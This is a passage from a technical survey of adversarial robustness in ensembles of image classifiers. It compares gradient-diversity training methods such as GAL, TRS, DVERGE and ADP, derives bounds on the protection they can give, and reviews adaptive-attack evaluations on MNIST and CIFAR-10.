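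The penalty is 0 for three equal lengths and $-0.17$ for lengths of 1, 2 and 3, so minimising it makes the lengths more unequal. The direction penalty has a similar flaw, as a small example shows.

### Three members in two dimensions

Suppose that three members have unit gradients $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, which point at 0, 53 and 90 degrees. The pairwise cosines are 0.6 between the first and second, 0.8 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third. GAL is therefore

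$$\log\big(e^{0.6} + e^{0.8} + e^{0}\big) = \log(1.82 + 2.23 + 1) = 1.62$$

Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the pairs' weights, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20. The rate at which GAL changes as a gradient turns is the sum, over the pairs that include that gradient, of the pair's weight times the rate at which its cosine changes. As the first gradient turns anticlockwise, towards the other two, GAL rises at a rate of $0.36 \times 0.8 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.49$ per radian. For the second and third gradients, the rates are $-0.02$ and $-0.46$. Gradient descent therefore turns the first gradient clockwise and the third anticlockwise, and hardly moves the middle one, which has a neighbour on each side. A step of size 1 takes the three gradients to about $-28$, 55 and 117 degrees and lowers GAL to 1.16. Further steps spread them out until they are 120 degrees apart.

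In a real network, the defender can't rotate the input gradients directly. The penalty changes them by changing the weights, and the classification loss works against any weight change that reduces accuracy.

The table compares how the penalties score several layouts. Lower is better.

| Angles of the three gradients | GAL | Average squared cosine | Average absolute cosine | Negative correlation (direction) |
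|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 53°, 90° | 1.62 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 1.36 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0°, 0°, 90° | 1.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 0°, 0°, 180° | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| All perpendicular (in three dimensions) | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The squared cosine is the same for three gradients spaced 120 degrees apart as for three spaced 60 degrees apart, because reversing a gradient does not affect it. With 60-degree spacing, though, a step along the middle gradient raises all three losses at once. In two dimensions, a penalty on the absolute cosine is even lower when two members have identical gradients and the third's is at right angles to them. With thousands of pixels, every pair of gradients can be orthogonal, so neither penalty requires such a compromise.

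The negative-correlation penalty is lowest, at $-0.67$, when two members have identical gradients and the third has the opposite one. No layout in any number of dimensions can score lower, because the penalty is linear in each $c_i$ separately and so reaches its minimum where every $c_i$ is 1 or $-1$. An attack on either of the identical members would then fool a majority of the ensemble. The ideal layout, with gradients 120 degrees apart, has no score because its average gradient is zero and has no direction. Luo and colleagues used small weights of 0.02 to 0.06, so their ensembles probably stayed far from the penalty's optimum, but the formula alone does not explain any diversity their training produced.

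### Adding a smoothness term

Low cosines at the training images say little about transfer if the gradients change quickly nearby. *TRS* therefore adds a second term for each pair of members, here $i$ and $j$:

$$S_{\text{smooth}} = \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r} \Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} L_i\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x} L_j\|_2\Big)$$

It searches a small region of radius $r$ around each training image for the point where the two gradients are longest, then trains the models to shorten them there. The paper's theory requires a limit on how fast gradients change, which is hard to penalise directly, so the method penalises gradient length instead. If no gradient in the region is longer than $G$, two gradients in the region can differ by at most $2G$.

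Short gradients also protect a model independently of diversity. If a member's gradient never exceeds length $G$ in the region, no perturbation $\delta$ that stays inside it can raise the loss by more than $G\|\delta\|_2$, regardless of the attack's source. Robustness in a TRS ensemble is therefore weak evidence about decorrelation unless an experiment separates the effects of the two terms. In the TRS paper's ablation, both terms mattered, and smoothness contributed slightly more.

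The search also takes a lot of computation. The defender runs projected gradient descent on the length of the gradient, and each step needs another second derivative, this time with respect to the image alone. Ten search steps would add about ten rounds of double backpropagation to every training step. The paper nonetheless describes the training as efficient, and it examines how robustness changes with fewer search steps.

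### Separating features or layers instead

DVERGE (2020) never computes a cosine. It starts from the theory that models share weaknesses because they use the same fragile features, and tries to stop members from using one another's. For members $i$ and $j$, the defender takes a training image $x_s$ with label $y_s$ and a second image $x$. The defender alters $x_s$ slightly until member $j$'s internal features resemble those it computes for $x$. To a person the result $x'_j$ still looks like $x_s$, and member $i$ learns to label it accordingly:

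$$\min_{\theta_i} \sum_{j\neq i} L_i\big(x'_j(x_s, x),\, y_s\big)$$

DVERGE reverses the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues by keeping the label that fits the visible content, so member $i$ learns to ignore the features that fool member $j$.

Training with DVERGE should make the members' gradients less similar, though its objective doesn't require this. DVERGE needs only first derivatives, but it has to run a small attack to make each training image. *TRS* describes it as essentially adversarial training in which the members attack one another. Part of its protection may therefore come from making each member more robust by itself, as with the smoothness term.

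LOTOS, short for "Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training Robust Ensembles", works on the weights. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ amplifies some input directions much more than others. LOTOS trains corresponding layers in different members to have different most-amplified directions. The link with gradients is clearest in the first layer, where the input gradient is $W^\top h$ and $h$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. If $v$ is the other member's most sensitive direction, the gradient's component along it satisfies

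$$v\cdot W^\top h = (Wv)\cdot h \le \|Wv\|\,\|h\|$$

Making $\|Wv\|$ small therefore limits that component on every image. The defender can find $v$ from the weights alone, so this approach needs neither input gradients nor second derivatives. The argument is weaker for deeper layers because their inputs are each network's own internal features, and a direction in one network's feature space may not correspond to the same image change in another's. Two gradients could still agree along directions that their layers amplify less.

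### Transfer between members

The first test of any of these methods is whether attacks on one member still fool the others. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of LeNets on MNIST with different goals for the cosine between their input gradients. They included pairs trained without a gradient goal, whereas the 2018 experiment compared orthogonal pairs only with parallel ones. The table shows transfer rates in both directions, averaged over 20 pairs, for an iterated sign attack and for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes the surrogate misclassify the input with high confidence. The cosines and clean accuracies come from separate sets of five pairs.

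| Training goal | Average cosine | Clean accuracy | Transfer, iterated sign | Transfer, Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | 99.1%, 99.2% | 27%, 31% | 4%, 5% |
| Orthogonal | 0.002 | 98.9%, 99.0% | 12%, 13% | 2%, 2% |
| Opposite | −0.910 | 98.1%, 98.0% | 44%, 49% | 46%, 49% |

Orthogonal training cut transfer by about half and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Adam and colleagues also kept the gradient lengths within each pair similar, which rules out a difference in length as the explanation, but they did not match the models' smoothness. The iterated attack had an L-infinity budget of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, that budget allows any change to the image. The experiment then tests whether an unrestricted attack on one model also fools the other, and provides less evidence about small perturbations.

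Pairs with opposite gradients did worst, although to first order attacks should not transfer between them. Adam and colleagues suggest that the cosines fell short of $-1$ and that an attack may first raise the second model's confidence and then overshoot into a region where that confidence drops. Both models may also remain sensitive along the same line through the image. Moving against a model's gradient can also lead to a wrong label, as Liu and colleagues saw in their map of five ImageNet networks. The poor performance of these pairs is strong evidence against training two-member ensembles to have opposite gradients. GAL's target is milder in larger ensembles, where its ideal cosine is closer to zero.

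Even so, GAL did not prevent attacks from transferring between members when *TRS* tested it. Under 50 steps of PGD, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10, only DVERGE and TRS had low transfer. The paper attributes GAL's failure to its lack of a smoothness term. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05, Luo and colleagues report less transfer between members of their own ensembles than between members of GAL ensembles.

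### Attacks from outside the ensemble

A real attacker is more likely to train a separate surrogate than to obtain a member of the ensemble. None of the penalties includes such a surrogate, so they can help only indirectly, by making it harder for one perturbation to fool several members. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this by attacking ensembles of five models through a separately trained ensemble of five with the same architecture. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, first without GAL and then with it. The perturbation budgets were 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 0.03 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10.

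| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, three layers (MNIST) | 99.4% → 99.2% | 85.7% → 96.9% | 0.7% → 16.9% |
| Convolutional, four layers (CIFAR-10) | 85.1% → 82.4% | 8.8% → 35.0% | 2.8% → 5.6% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 88.9% → 84.0% | 8.6% → 50.0% | 3.2% → 11.7% |
| Mixed architectures (CIFAR-10) | 89.7% → 88.2% | 10.6% → 42.4% | 3.1% → 7.1% |

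On CIFAR-10 the gains at the small budget are large, but most of them disappear when the budget triples, as the first-order theory predicts.

Some of the improvement may also come from the training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi added copies of the training images with random noise applied, so that the models' gradients would differ near each image as well as at the image itself. They mention these copies only for the ensembles trained with GAL. Training on noisy images can by itself make a model more robust, so a baseline trained with the same noise would have shown how much the penalty added.

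In ensemble adversarial training, the defender attacks a fixed, previously trained model and adds the resulting images to the training data. On the ResNet-20 ensemble, this did better than GAL, with a worst-case accuracy of 65.9% at the small budget and 30.5% at the large one. It also reduced clean accuracy less, by 1.0 point compared with 4.9 for GAL. Adding GAL to ensemble adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy to 71.3% and 46.3%, with clean accuracy at 84.7%.

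*TRS* used a stricter test. The attacker ran 50 steps of PGD on each of three ordinary ensembles, with three, five and eight members, using two loss functions and three random starting points. The attack counted as a success if any of the resulting 18 images fooled the target. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, the TRS ensemble kept over 85% accuracy, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE, the next best. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, it kept over 25%, while every other method fell below 6%. At very small budgets, TRS and DVERGE performed about equally well. One would expect shorter gradients throughout a region to give an advantage at large budgets, so these figures support the full method much more than its cosine penalty.

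### Accuracy and scale

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the method and the network. *TRS* describes its loss as negligible. In ensembles of three, Luo and colleagues' penalties lowered clean accuracy from 86.4% to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.4% to 91.8% on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When they trained the same ensembles with GAL, using the weight that Kariyappa and Qureshi recommend, accuracy fell to 80.7% and 89.3%. With deeper networks, GAL's accuracy on FashionMNIST fell to 67.2% in one case and 52.6% in another. A weight that works for one architecture can evidently greatly reduce accuracy in another, and searching for a good one adds to the total training time.

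These ensembles all classified images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. On ImageNet, the gradients of ordinary networks are already closer to orthogonal, so a penalty has much less alignment to remove. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* still found a benefit on ImageNet, but each round of double backpropagation also takes more computation with larger images.

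## How much protection can decorrelated gradients give in principle?

Suppose decorrelation training makes the input gradients of every pair of ensemble members orthogonal. If an attacker has only one member's weights, perturbing an input along that member's gradient does not change the other members' losses, to first order. An attacker with all the weights can treat the ensemble as a single model, and we can use simple geometry to calculate how much larger a perturbation this takes than attacking one member.

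### Averaging the members' scores

The following arithmetic does not come from a published paper. It assumes two classes, linear members and an L2 budget with no limits on pixel values. Each of the $N$ members gives the image a score of $m$ in favour of the correct label. Each score has a gradient of length $g$, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine $r$. A perturbation of size $e_0 = m/g$ can change the answer of any member alone.

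If the defender averages the scores, the result is still $m$, but its gradient is the average of the members' gradients. The squared length of their sum contains $N$ products of a gradient with itself, each $g^2$, and $N(N-1)$ products of two different gradients, each $rg^2$. Therefore

$$\|\bar g\| = g\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}}, \qquad e_{\text{ensemble}} = e_0\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}}$$

Orthogonal members raise the necessary budget by a factor of only $\sqrt N$. Three of them raise it 1.73 times, and tripling it takes nine, all of which must run on every image. For three members, the formula gives:

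| Common cosine | Length of averaged gradient | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g$ | $e_0$ |
| 0.25 | $0.71g$ | $1.41e_0$ |
| 0 | $0.58g$ | $1.73e_0$ |
| −0.5 | 0 | no budget is enough |

Ordinary ensembles already get much of this benefit. The average cosines in earlier experiments were about 0.21 for small digit classifiers, 0.14 for a pair of CIFAR-10 networks and 0.04 for a pair of ImageNet networks. At those values, an attack on three members needs a budget of 1.45, 1.53 and 1.67 times $e_0$, respectively. Making the members' gradients exactly orthogonal would raise these budgets by 19%, 13% and 4%.

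The gain is only a square root even though orthogonal members have very few weaknesses in common. Adam and Speciel calculate that only about $1/2^N$ of all directions lower the confidence of all $N$ orthogonal members at once, or one in 512 for nine members. Random noise would seldom point in such a direction, but an attacker with the weights can compute one by averaging the gradients.

The formula also shows why decorrelation may do little against a surrogate from outside the ensemble. If the surrogate's gradient has cosine $c$ with every member's gradient, a step of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the average score by $\varepsilon c g$, regardless of the cosines between the members' gradients. Orthogonal member gradients still allow $c$ to be as high as $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.58 for three members and far above the values that researchers usually measure between separate networks.

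Under an L-infinity budget, the square-root rule no longer holds in general, because the budget an attack needs depends on the L1 length of the averaged gradient. If two members have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the average is $(1, 1)$, which has the same L1 length as either one, so averaging adds no protection. Gradients of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are also orthogonal, but their average is $(1, 0)$, which has half the L1 length and so doubles the necessary budget. The factor is $\sqrt N$ again if the entries of the gradients follow independent normal distributions.

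Orthogonal gradients give less protection when members differ in robustness. Suppose two members have equal margins and orthogonal gradients of lengths 1 and 4. Their plain average has a gradient of length 2.06, so it is easier to fool than the first member alone. The best weights, 16/17 and 1/17, reduce the length to 0.97, only 3% below the first member's. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) searches for weights that cancel part of the members' sensitivity, and notes that equal weights cannot guarantee this when there are few models.

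### The lowest possible common cosine

The squared length of a sum cannot be negative, so $1+(N-1)r$ cannot be either. The lowest cosine that all pairs can share is therefore $-1/(N-1)$, or −0.5 for three members. At this value the GAL penalty is smallest and the averaged gradient is zero. A linear ensemble has the same gradient everywhere, so no perturbation of any size changes its score, but it also gives every image the same score and label, which makes it useless as a classifier.

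A nonlinear ensemble can have a zero gradient at every training image and still be accurate, as long as its score changes between them. If it correctly classifies two images of different classes a distance $D$ apart, its prediction must change somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of the images is within $D/2$ of a change. This limit is fairly loose. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues had to move a digit by about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class before a logistic regression changed its prediction, whereas a perturbation of about 1.6 in an adversarial direction was enough to make an undefended network misclassify.

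Curvature usually causes trouble sooner. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, which shares its lead author with *TRS*, prove conditions for an averaged ensemble to withstand every L2 perturbation smaller than $\rho$. Let $\bar m$ be the average gap between the members' confidence in the correct label and in a given wrong one, and let $\bar g$ now be the gradient of that gap. If the gradient of each confidence changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the ensemble is safe when, for every wrong label,

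$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\bar m}{\rho} - \beta\rho$$

It can be safe only if the same inequality holds with a plus sign in front of $\beta\rho$. For linear members, $\beta$ is zero, so the two conditions coincide and the largest safe $\rho$ is $\bar m/\|\bar g\|$, the ceiling derived above.

Curvature reduces the benefit of diversity. Suppose $\bar m = 0.5$, each member's gradient has length 2 and $\beta = 5$. The first condition then guarantees safety up to a distance of 0.174 for three identical members, 0.221 for three orthogonal ones and 0.316 if the averaged gradient is zero. Orthogonality increases the guaranteed distance by a factor of 1.27, compared with 1.73 without curvature, and a zero averaged gradient increases it by a factor of only 1.8. The actual safe distances may be larger, since the theorem allows for the worst curvature in every direction.

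### Choosing one member at random

Some defenders draw a single member for each input, which takes only as much computation as running one network. The same assumptions as before, with orthogonal gradients and equal odds for every member, give another piece of unpublished arithmetic. Fooling $k$ members means moving $e_0$ along each of $k$ perpendicular directions, a total distance of $\sqrt k\,e_0$. The attack then succeeds with probability $k/N$. For four members:

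| Budget | Success against a random member | Success against the average |
|---|---|---|
| $e_0$ | 25% | 0% |
| $1.41e_0$ | 50% | 0% |
| $1.73e_0$ | 75% | 0% |
| $2e_0$ | 100% | 100% |

Choosing a member at random is better than using one fixed member, which always fails at $e_0$, but averaging is at least as good as random choice at every budget. Random choice also protects less if the attacker can retry. An input that fools one of the four members has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent draws.

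A majority vote falls between the two. The attacker must fool two of three members with orthogonal gradients, which takes $1.41e_0$, compared with $1.73e_0$ for averaging. Lowering the cosine between each pair of gradients to −0.5 raises the budget for fooling two members to $2e_0$. The averaged gradient is then zero, but a vote or a random draw can still fail at a moderate budget.

### When randomisation beats the best member

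Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, developed a theory that assumes nothing about linearity, gradients or the type of budget. They study the adversarial risk $\eta$, the expected error rate when the attacker knows each ensemble member and its probability of being drawn, but not which member the defender will draw.

With two members, each image belongs to one of five cases. The attacker may be able to fool both members only with different perturbations (a share $p_1$ of images), both with the same perturbation ($p_2$), only the first ($p_3$), only the second ($p_4$), or neither. If the defender draws the members with probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the risk is

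$$\eta = p_1\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) + p_2 + p_3\alpha_1 + p_4\alpha_2$$

Only the first term rewards randomisation, because there the attacker must guess which member to target. The members' own risks are $\eta_1 = p_1+p_2+p_3$ and $\eta_2 = p_1+p_2+p_4$. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that randomising beats the better member if and only if

$$p_1 > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

In that case the best policy is a fair coin toss, with risk $(\eta_1+\eta_2-p_1)/2$. Otherwise the defender should always use the better member. For example, if the members' risks are 50% and 54% and $p_1$ is 10%, the coin toss has a risk of 47%. If the second member's risk is 62% instead, the coin toss has a risk of 51%, which is worse than the 50% from using the first member alone.

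In the linear example with orthogonal gradients, an image counts towards $p_1$ only while the budget is between $e_0$ and $1.41e_0$. Below that range no perturbation fools either member, and above it a single perturbation can fool both. Orthogonality therefore makes a gain possible over a fairly narrow range of budgets.

For $M$ members in order of increasing risk, Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that any randomised ensemble satisfies

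$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k} \le \eta \le \eta_M$$

Four members with risks of 40% could at best reach 10%, and only if no perturbation fooled more than one of them. The lower bound also shows why one robust member can't make up for many weak ones. If the first member has a risk of 30% and attacks always succeed on the rest, the ensemble needs at least four members before it can do better than the first alone. With two members, randomising never helps if the second's risk is more than twice the first's.

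The upper bound means that drawing a member at random is never riskier than using the worst member, but averaging the members can be. Suppose there are two images, and the attacker can fool the first member only on the first image and the second member only on the second, so each member has a risk of 50%. If the fooled member is much more confident than the other on each image, the average is wrong on both and has a risk of 100%. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, 2023) derives precise conditions under which an ensemble of robust classifiers is more robust than every member, and others under which it is less robust.

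### Accuracy limits diversity

Members that are all accurate must respond to some of the same evidence, which conflicts with decorrelating their gradients. The conflict is easy to calculate for linear members, though this arithmetic is again unpublished. Suppose every member gives a score of at least $m$ to an image of one class and at most $-m$ to an image of the other, a distance $D$ away. Each member's score falls by at least $2m$ over that distance, so its gradient has a component of at least $2m/D$ along the line between the images. This component is at least a fraction $2e_0/D$ of the gradient's full length.

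The squares of these fractions add up to at most 1 for orthogonal gradients, so the number of accurate members with orthogonal gradients is at most

$$N \le \left(\frac{D}{2e_0}\right)^2$$

If $D$ is $8e_0$, there can be 16 such members, and averaging them raises the budget to $4e_0$, or $D/2$. Doubling each member's robustness while $D$ stays the same cuts the limit from 16 members to four. The maximum budget is still $D/2$, so diversity can add less protection when the members are more robust. Tramèr and colleagues' limit on orthogonal adversarial directions rests on the same geometry, but it applies to many directions for a single model, whereas here many models share a single direction.

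Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of shared evidence in real data. They changed each test image by an L2 distance of 4 along the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, without using any model. People could still read the digits easily, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
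| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

How much models can differ without losing accuracy depends on how much redundant evidence the data contain. Linear and quadratic models whose weights did not align with the difference between the class averages had low accuracy on this task. Any accurate pair of these models therefore shares a weakness that no diversity penalty could remove without hurting accuracy. The convolutional network kept much more of its accuracy, so the constraint is weaker for models that can use other evidence. The digits with two altered central pixels gave a quadratic model such evidence, so attacks did not transfer between it and a linear model.

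Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of clean images, but their clean accuracy doesn't limit how often they disagree on attacked ones. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study collections of models with nearly the same accuracy. They show that two models' error rates on a set of attacked inputs differ by at most the share of those inputs on which they disagree. Switching models after an attack can therefore help only if the new model disagrees with the first on the attacked inputs. In their experiments with small decision trees, trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data also better withstood attacks on that tree.

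Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target several models at once, but expect this to be difficult because it takes a lot of computation and a shared perturbation may not exist. For neural networks, the added computation is small, since attacking the average takes one backward pass per member at each step. The lack of a shared perturbation is an obstacle only while the perturbation budget is below the ceiling.

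It is also easy to make an ensemble's members disagree in useless ways. Adam and Speciel give the example of an ensemble with one member per class, each of which always outputs its own class. No perturbation can fool every member, since one of them is always right, but their outputs don't depend on the image at all.

### Diverse members that are also robust

The ceiling is a multiple of $e_0$, so diversity can protect most when each member is hard to fool on its own. Doubling $e_0$ gains as much as replacing one model with four orthogonal ones. Adam and Speciel expect that three copies of one adversarially trained model might well beat three ordinary models, although the copies share half of all directions and the ordinary models share only about an eighth.

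Dbouk and Shanbhag tested randomised ensembles of robust members. Their method, BARRE, trains the first member with ordinary adversarial training. Each later member starts from the previous one's weights and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble, including the new member. They compared BARRE with members adversarially trained separately from different random starting weights, with no diversity term. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, for ensembles of five members (four for ResNet-18).

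| Network | One member | Separately trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

The attack was designed for randomised ensembles because standard PGD can miss perturbations that fool them. The pair's earlier *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this for ensembles with linear members.

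Most of the gain came from random differences between robust members, and BARRE's joint training added only 0.3 to 1.6 points. Five ResNet-20s, each as robust as the first, could reach a robust accuracy of up to 88% under the lower bound on risk. Their actual robust accuracy is far lower because the same perturbations fool many of the members. With two ResNet-20s, BARRE reached 44.4%. If the second member was as robust as the first, the coin-toss formula implies that $p_1$ was only about 5% of images, although the attack could fool each member on 58%.

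Yang and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack. They use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The noise limits curvature, so the method can certify, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation within a given L2 distance changes the answer. At a distance of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 21.9% for one model and 24.2% for an ordinary ensemble of three. Training three members for diverse gradients and larger confidence margins raised it to 30.3%. The two training goals together produced this clear gain, and the best results came from starting with members that were already robust.

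A defender could also spend the same computation on one larger model. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that larger adversarially trained networks match the robustness of MRBoost, a leading method for averaged ensembles, with no more computation per image. Randomised ensembles need less computation per image than averaged ones. Four ResNet-18s trained with BARRE came within 0.1 points of four averaged MRBoost members while running only one network per image, although the defender still has to train and store all four.

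## Do gradient-diverse ensembles survive adaptive attacks?

An attacker who has all the weights can fool the average of three linear models with orthogonal gradients using only 1.73 times the perturbation needed to fool a single model. Several ensembles of deep networks have appeared to be much more robust, but weak attacks can also give that impression, and most of the reported gains have shrunk or vanished under stronger attacks.

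### What a fair test requires

An attack can fail because no adversarial image exists within the budget or because the attack did not find one, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined 13 published defences, three of them ensembles, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks had been designed for earlier defences. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced.

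An attack used to test an ensemble should differentiate the whole system, including the step that combines the members' outputs, and its loss must suit the combination rule. Suppose three members vote between two labels. One perturbation leaves them with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.99 on the correct label, and another leaves all three at 0.55. Only the first makes the majority vote wrong, but its average probability is 0.60, so an attack that minimises the average would select the second. An attack with an unsuitable loss sometimes succeeds anyway, as one did against a mixed-precision ensemble that votes, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

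Numerical error can also destroy gradients. Verma and Swami trained an ensemble in which each network sorts the classes into two groups differently, so that the pattern of answers identifies the label. Their code passed the networks' outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which is numerically very unstable. In their test, the ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The ensemble can give that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

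The re-examination removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm and used a loss based on the gap between the raw scores. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when the attack targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts per label, and a success at any step counted.

Raising the budget is an easy way to catch such errors. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image entirely, so robust accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, found that a momentum attack still left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy at that budget. On another ResNet-20, single-step FGSM brought accuracy to zero while the iterated attacks did not. Both results are signs of gradient masking. A defence can pass this check and still mask its gradients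 at small budgets.

An attack also needs several random starts per image and enough steps that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. Running many attacks of the same kind adds little. Iterated FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack all follow the same gradient, so if one gets stuck, the others probably will too. A better check is an attack that only queries the model, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, or one that approaches the decision boundary from the other side.

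An evaluator can also test the attack itself by replacing the network's last layer and training the new one so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial image nearby. An attack that misses these adversarial images is too weak to use for judging the original defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the attack from a published evaluation, and it passed only 60% of the time.

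### Diverse outputs: ADP

Pang and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). It asks the members to agree on the correct label but to disagree about which wrong labels are the next most likely. For members with probability vectors $f_m$ and a combined prediction $f$, training minimises

$$\sum_m L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_m(x), y\big) - \alpha H\big(f(x)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{Vol}^2\big(\{f_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\big)$$

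Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $H$ is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. $\mathrm{Vol}$ is the volume spanned by the members' probability vectors after removing the leading label's entry and rescaling each vector to length one. Suppose two members both give "cat" 90%. If one gives the remaining 10% to "dog" and the other gives it to "truck", the rescaled vectors are perpendicular and the volume is 1. If both give it to "dog", the volume is 0.

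*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) suggests that this diversity could reduce transfer, but ADP doesn't require the members' gradients to differ. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. In the cat example, both members could compute that probability in the same way, and their input gradients would be identical even though ADP's volume term is at its maximum. A perturbation that lowers the probability of "cat" in one member would lower it equally in the other.

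Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy for their strongest CIFAR-10 ensemble at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The 2020 re-examination flagged two of their other results as suspicious. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble outscored an adversarially trained model, 30.4% to 27.8%, even though ADP, the method used to train the ensemble, does not train on adversarial images. Iterated FGSM, which starts from the clean image, also lowered accuracy more than PGD, although PGD's random starting point usually makes an attack stronger.

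Both attacks took only 10 steps, each one tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its clean value reaches the edge of the budget only if all 10 steps go the same way. A pixel that starts at a random value may begin on the wrong side of its clean value and fall short even then. If all the steps go the same way, pixels with a random start end at 75% of the budget on average, which may explain why the random start weakened the attack.

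The re-examination used the published weights and started from the published attack. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds another.

| Attack on ADP, budget 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
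| Repeated runs of that attack | 0% |

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. It succeeded on images where PGD got stuck. Most of the drop in accuracy, however, came from taking larger steps and more of them, which anyone testing the defence could have tried. The team contacted the inventors of all 13 defences before publishing. One group did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

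### White-box results for gradient-diverse ensembles

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* lists the Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) among the defences that the 2020 re-examination broke, but GAL was not one of those 13 defences. The evidence against it comes from *TRS*, which attacked several kinds of ensemble with full knowledge of their weights. The table gives robust accuracy under FGSM and under 50 steps of PGD. The baseline, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, was attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a larger perturbation budget. Dashes mark combinations that neither comparison covers.

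| Training | CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.031 | MNIST, PGD, 0.1 | MNIST, PGD, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (no gradient penalty) | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | – | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | – | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% | – | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| TRS's cosine penalty alone | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
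| Cosine and gradient length at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | – | 73.4% | 30.2% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% | – | 69.2% | 28.8% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% | – | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| One adversarially trained model | – | – | – | 45.7% | – | – |

The cosine penalty alone gave good protection against single-step FGSM but none against PGD, even though PGD had half the budget. The penalty acts only at the clean image, so it doesn't control the gradients at the points PGD reaches after its first step. AdaBoost, an older method that trains ensemble members sequentially and gives more weight to earlier mistakes, did slightly better than the penalty under PGD.

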